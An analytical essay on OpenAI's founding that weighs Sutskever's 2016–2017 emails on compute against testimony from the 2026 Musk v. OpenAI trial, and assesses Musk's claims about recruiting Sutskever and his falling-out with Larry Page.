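Just after midnight on 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to the other founders that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", which didn't sound "super hard" to him. He wanted a significant result within six to nine months. Sutskever answered the next morning that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. He thought the lab could produce a respectable result in that time, but something that changed the field would take longer.

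He also told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". Computers might also be too slow, he said, "but we can't tell". In his view, top people produced the ideas, and massive clusters of computers were "very worth getting" but mattered less.

Sixteen months later, in the June 2017 update, he wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He explained that in the past, a lab with a hundred machines could run a hundred experiments at once but could not make any one of them much bigger or faster, so a university with one machine could run the same experiments as Google, just fewer of them. By 2017, engineers could make hundreds of chips work together on one experiment. If a hundred machines share the work perfectly, Google can finish in a week an experiment that would take the university almost two years.

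Sutskever estimated that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. Each experiment on the simple version of Dota already used more than 1,000 processor cores. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the "least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

On 12 July Sutskever made the case in more detail, arguing that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, he said, researchers lose track of what they were trying, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The speed of the hardware therefore limits what anyone can discover. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

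OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, and the total would be more than the lab had spent on everything in 2016. The hardware budget would then have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

He still cared about ideas. The July email lists those still missing, such as how to build a curious system, or one that could use what it had learned about counting to learn multiplication. In 2016 he had expected ideas to come from talented people, but in 2017 he thought that, with enough hardware, researchers would find the right algorithms fairly quickly.

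He was writing to his main funder, so he had a strong incentive to make hardware sound decisive. But he could point to recent work at other companies, including a Facebook paper in which 256 GPUs trained an image network almost 256 times as fast as one GPU. The Dota program was also improving as the team added machines.

In the same email he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from a startup called Cerebras. This is hard to reconcile with the announced aim of spreading AI as evenly as possible, but it fits better with his January 2016 email, in which he had promised people the benefits of AI and not the means of building it.

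In May 2026 Sutskever made much the same argument under oath. According to WIRED, he testified that a computer on the scale of the human brain would take "a lot of dollars". When the judge asked how more computing had helped the lab, he compared it to "the difference between an ant and a cat". He added, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." He said donations had brought "reasonable success", but the consensus was to become a for-profit.

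This testimony helped OpenAI and, through his shares, Sutskever. But his emails to Musk, written years before the lawsuit, support what he said about compute. There is also some support for the consensus. On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's long email, Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the lab, that Musk now thought a nonprofit "may not be the right one", and that "ilya and I agree". None of this proves that donors would have refused to pay for 5,000 GPUs, which would have cost less than 2% of the billion dollars in the announcement.

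## How well do Elon Musk's accounts of the recruitment fight hold up?

Musk's accounts are partly right. Sutskever wavered before he left Google, and Musk badly wanted him. But the emails and Brockman's testimony suggest Brockman and Altman did most of the persuading at the end. Musk's friendship with Larry Page, which he says the recruitment destroyed, may have ended months earlier.

### What Musk has said since 2023

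In April 2023 Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because of late-night talks about AI safety at Page's house in Palo Alto. He said Page hadn't taken the subject seriously enough and "got very upset" with him over OpenAI. The next month he told CNBC that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) quotes both interviews, and in those passages Musk talks about Page, not Sutskever.

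Musk told Walter Isaacson, whose biography of him came out in September 2023, that Larry Page "felt betrayed and was really mad at me for personally recruiting Ilya", and then refused to spend time with him.

Musk said more about the fight on Lex Fridman's podcast on 9 November 2023, as Mollman reported in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said it was "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other", meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and that Sutskever "went back and forth". He called Sutskever's decision to join "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful" and the "key moment" in the end of his friendship with Page.

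Musk was recalling these events about eight years later. He had not yet sued OpenAI, but he already had a grievance against it. Earlier in 2023, he had complained on Twitter that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company".

Musk first told the story under oath in a deposition on 26 September 2025. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he called Sutskever "the most crucial recruit" and again linked the recruitment to his falling-out with Page.

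At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that he had been "instrumental" in recruiting Sutskever, who he said was then among perhaps the top three AI researchers in the world (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026)). This time he described his opponents as Page and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, who had tried several times to keep Sutskever at Google. After Sutskever joined OpenAI, Musk said, Page "refused to speak to me ever again" (Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026)).

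Musk also made broader claims in court that are easier to check. He said that he came up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided "all of the initial funding". But the earliest email about the project is from Altman, in May 2015, and Musk replied only that it was probably worth a conversation. Musk may have had a similar idea by then. Altman testified that he put in $3.75 million himself when the nonprofit started, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The name could well be Musk's, since Brockman asked him for suggestions that November.

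Musk is also inconsistent with numbers. He told Carlson that Google had three-quarters of the world's AI talent, told Fridman it had about two-thirds, and told the jury it had all of it. This is a reason to check the details of his accounts, though none of it shows that he is wrong about Sutskever.

### Did Musk win Sutskever over?

The best-supported part of Musk's story is that Sutskever kept changing his mind. Brockman, Musk's opponent in the lawsuit, testified on 4 May 2026 that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", Local News Matters reported.

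Accounts differ on who persuaded Sutskever to join OpenAI. Brockman said he spoke with Sutskever several times, pressed him for a commitment as the launch approached, and got a yes in a last-minute text message.

The emails from launch day fit Brockman's version better. Musk had to ask Altman whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, so he was probably not the one dealing with Sutskever in those last hours. Altman replied that Sutskever "just gave his word", without saying to whom. Altman may have got the answer himself or been passing on the news of Brockman's text.

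Still, emails are poor evidence about persuasion, because most of it happens on the phone or in person. When Musk offered that day to call anyone who seemed uncertain, he wrote "personally too", which may have meant that he had already called some people, perhaps including Sutskever, or only that he would make calls on top of the pay rise Altman had just suggested. He could have talked to Sutskever for hours in November without it showing up in the released emails.

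Altman has given Musk some credit. In September 2023, before the lawsuit, he said on a podcast that Musk was "definitely a talent magnet". The praise is somewhat more credible because Altman had also called Musk a "jerk". In court, he described Musk as a "critical contributor". Neither compliment was about Sutskever in particular.

Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur early on, Fortune (2026) reported. But in texts to Brockman before the launch, he worried that Musk would make the lab a stressful place to work. He could easily have felt both. Only Sutskever really knows who persuaded him, and he didn't say in his testimony, as far as the coverage shows.

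Musk's most important contribution was probably money. Sutskever expected him to be "bankrolling" the lab, and a nonprofit without a rich backer could hardly have paid a researcher $1.9 million in its first year. But Sutskever also needed to believe in the people he would work with every day, and Musk contributed much less to that. Brockman testified that Altman was around a lot more often than Musk in the early days, according to Lopatto and Lawler.

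"Instrumental" is a fair word for Musk's part, but when he told Isaacson that he had recruited Sutskever "personally", he left out at least two other people.

### Was the opponent Hassabis, or Page and Brin?

When Musk described the recruitment fight in 2023, he mostly named Hassabis, but in 2026 he named Page and Brin. The 2023 account seems odd at first because Sutskever worked at Google Brain and Hassabis was not his boss.

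Both versions could be true. Hassabis could have urged Sutskever to stay at Google or tried to recruit him to DeepMind. The word "mostly" also allows for other people's involvement. An offer of $6 million a year would presumably have needed approval from someone very senior, such as Page or Brin.

If Hassabis did want Sutskever for DeepMind, the trial blog that described Google's $6 million offer as a DeepMind offer may have been right. But Musk's word is weak evidence for this, because he often talks about Google and DeepMind as if they were the same. He told Carlson that "Google's DeepMind" had most of the AI talent, which leaves out Google Brain.

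Emails from the time offer a little evidence about Hassabis's role and none about Page's or Brin's. On launch day, Altman heard a rumour of DeepMind counteroffers, but it concerned the whole team, and Brockman later attributed the bid for Sutskever simply to Google.

Musk was also preoccupied with DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He may have known that Hassabis was calling Sutskever, or assumed that Hassabis was behind any resistance from Google.

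By 2026 Musk had a reason to stress Page's role, because their quarrel was central to what he told the jury. But his account may have changed less than it seems, since Reuters was summarising more than seven hours of testimony and Musk may have mentioned Hassabis as well.

Nobody on Google's side has given their own account of the recruitment. Page hasn't commented, according to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, and Brin and Hassabis are not known to have made a public statement about it. In *Ego, fear and money*, a 2023 New York Times article on the AI race by Metz, Weise and colleagues, Hassabis talks about finding DeepMind's first big investor but not about Sutskever.

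### Did the recruitment end the friendship with Page?

Musk and Page were close friends for years. Musk often stayed at Page's house when he was in Silicon Valley, and Page found it funny that Musk was "kind of homeless". By most accounts, they fell out over AI, but the accounts differ on when.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Musk and Page argue at Musk's birthday party about whether AI could replace humans | Isaacson, reported by Thier |
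| Soon after | Musk urges Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google | Isaacson, reported by Thier |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Thier |
| 2014 | Page says he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity | Thier |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to Altman's plan for a lab | Email |
| July 2015 | Page calls Musk a "speciesist" at another birthday party | Metz and colleagues |
| 14 August 2015 | Musk and Page meet at DeepMind's ethics board | Metz and colleagues |
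| 11 December 2015 | Sutskever commits to OpenAI | Email |
| 2016 | Fortune includes Musk and Page in a list of business leaders who are close friends | Thier |

According to Metz and colleagues, the 2015 party lasted three days at a resort in Napa Valley. On the first night, Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit after dinner. Page said humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk later said the insult was "the last straw".

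The 2015 date for the insult is probably right. The reporters spoke to two people who were at the party, and Musk also dated the conversation to 2015 in his testimony (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The quarrel Isaacson dates to 2013 may be the same one with the wrong date, or it may be a separate argument, since two friends who stayed up late talking about AI could easily have fallen out over it more than once.

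This date also casts doubt on Musk's statement to the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" Musk agreed to Altman's plan for the lab on 24 June. If Page used the word in July, it came too late to be the reason for the plan, though it may have made Musk more determined. His account to Carlson, that a series of talks with Page had worried him, fits the emails better.

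The July date also makes it harder to blame the break on Sutskever. Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party, and that Musk's dinner with Altman and the researchers came a few weeks later. Sutskever didn't commit until December, so if this timeline is right, his decision came too late to have ended the friendship.

Musk and Page may not have fallen out all at once. They were in the same room on 14 August, when Musk hosted DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. Musk has called the insult the last straw, but he has also called the recruitment the key moment. Most likely, they were already on bad terms after July, and Page cut off any remaining contact when Musk helped to hire away one of Google's best researchers.

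Fortune's list barely changes this, because the magazine could have compiled it in 2016 from older material, like Page's remark about charity. At most, the list suggests that the break wasn't yet public.

Musk also had grounds for resentment, which he tends to leave out when he describes Page's anger. He had invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, and had told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". The sale to Google made him money but left him with no stake. Metz and colleagues cite his anger over that loss as one reason he built his own lab.

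### What each side had to gain in court

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "without Elon Musk there would be no OpenAI, pure and simple". Musk was asking the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay more than $150 billion. A bigger role in the founding made it easier to see OpenAI as a charity he had created on certain conditions, and the defendants' fortunes as built on his gift.

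The story about Page helped Musk in a different way, by making him look like someone who had lost a close friend over AI safety and was acting on principle. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that the outcome could depend on what people made of his motives. Musk was also a competitor with his own AI company.

OpenAI wanted Musk to look like a donor who had left after losing a struggle for control. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that his clients "had the nerve to go on and succeed without him". In December 2024, before the trial, OpenAI published its own timeline of Musk's role, which begins with him questioning the nonprofit structure.

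Brockman had a more personal interest. Molo had made him confirm that he owned a stake worth close to $30 billion and had contributed no money to get it. Later that day, when his own lawyer questioned him, Brockman told the story about recruiting Sutskever, which gave the jury an example of what he had contributed instead. The story may still be true, and the emails fit it fairly well, but a copy of the text message would be better evidence than Brockman's description of it.

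The trial did not settle who recruited Sutskever. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the verdict, said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

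Jurors also never reached one of OpenAI's defences, which concerned Musk's own recruiting. OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away its employees to create a rival AI business, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. Brockman had testified that Musk offered Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, a job running Tesla's self-driving work, then told Brockman he had "an apology and a confession" to make.

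Musk continued to give the same account of OpenAI's purpose after he lost. In July 2026 he told The Economist that he had backed the lab to counter Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### Was Sutskever the "linchpin"?

Musk called Sutskever a linchpin, meaning that OpenAI would have failed without him. This is plausible for the first year or two, when the lab relied on him for scientific judgement and to attract other researchers.

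Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, partly supported the claim at the trial. He said that Brockman and Sutskever were the "main leaders" in the early days, according to *Achiam talked about the roles of Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever* (2026). He called Sutskever a "scientific visionary" who described a future with football fields of silicon chips making calculations. But he also gave much of the credit to Brockman, the "engineering workhorse" who pushed to build the large systems that would train the AI.

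OpenAI's early results also depended on other people. Brockman testified that the Dota project was his idea, and that Jakub Pachocki trained the first version of the program on just 16 processor cores. The team then doubled the cores every week, and by Brockman's account the program got twice as good each time. These results strongly supported the argument about compute that Sutskever was making to Musk in 2017. Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, a year after Microsoft began to finance the company.

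Musk doesn't seem to have thought Sutskever was so hard to replace while they were working together. Brockman testified that in August 2017 Altman suggested splitting the shares of a for-profit company equally among the four of them. Musk rejected the idea, telling the others they were great but he "could start another AI company tomorrow". Altman told the jury he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya" because Musk's proposals for dividing the shares didn't reflect their work.

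Brockman, a defendant, also says that when Musk left in 2018, Musk told him OpenAI had "no hope — zero percent chance". Sutskever was still leading its research at the time. If Brockman remembered this correctly, Musk decided that Sutskever was the linchpin only after OpenAI had succeeded without Musk, when the claim let him take some of the credit for that success.
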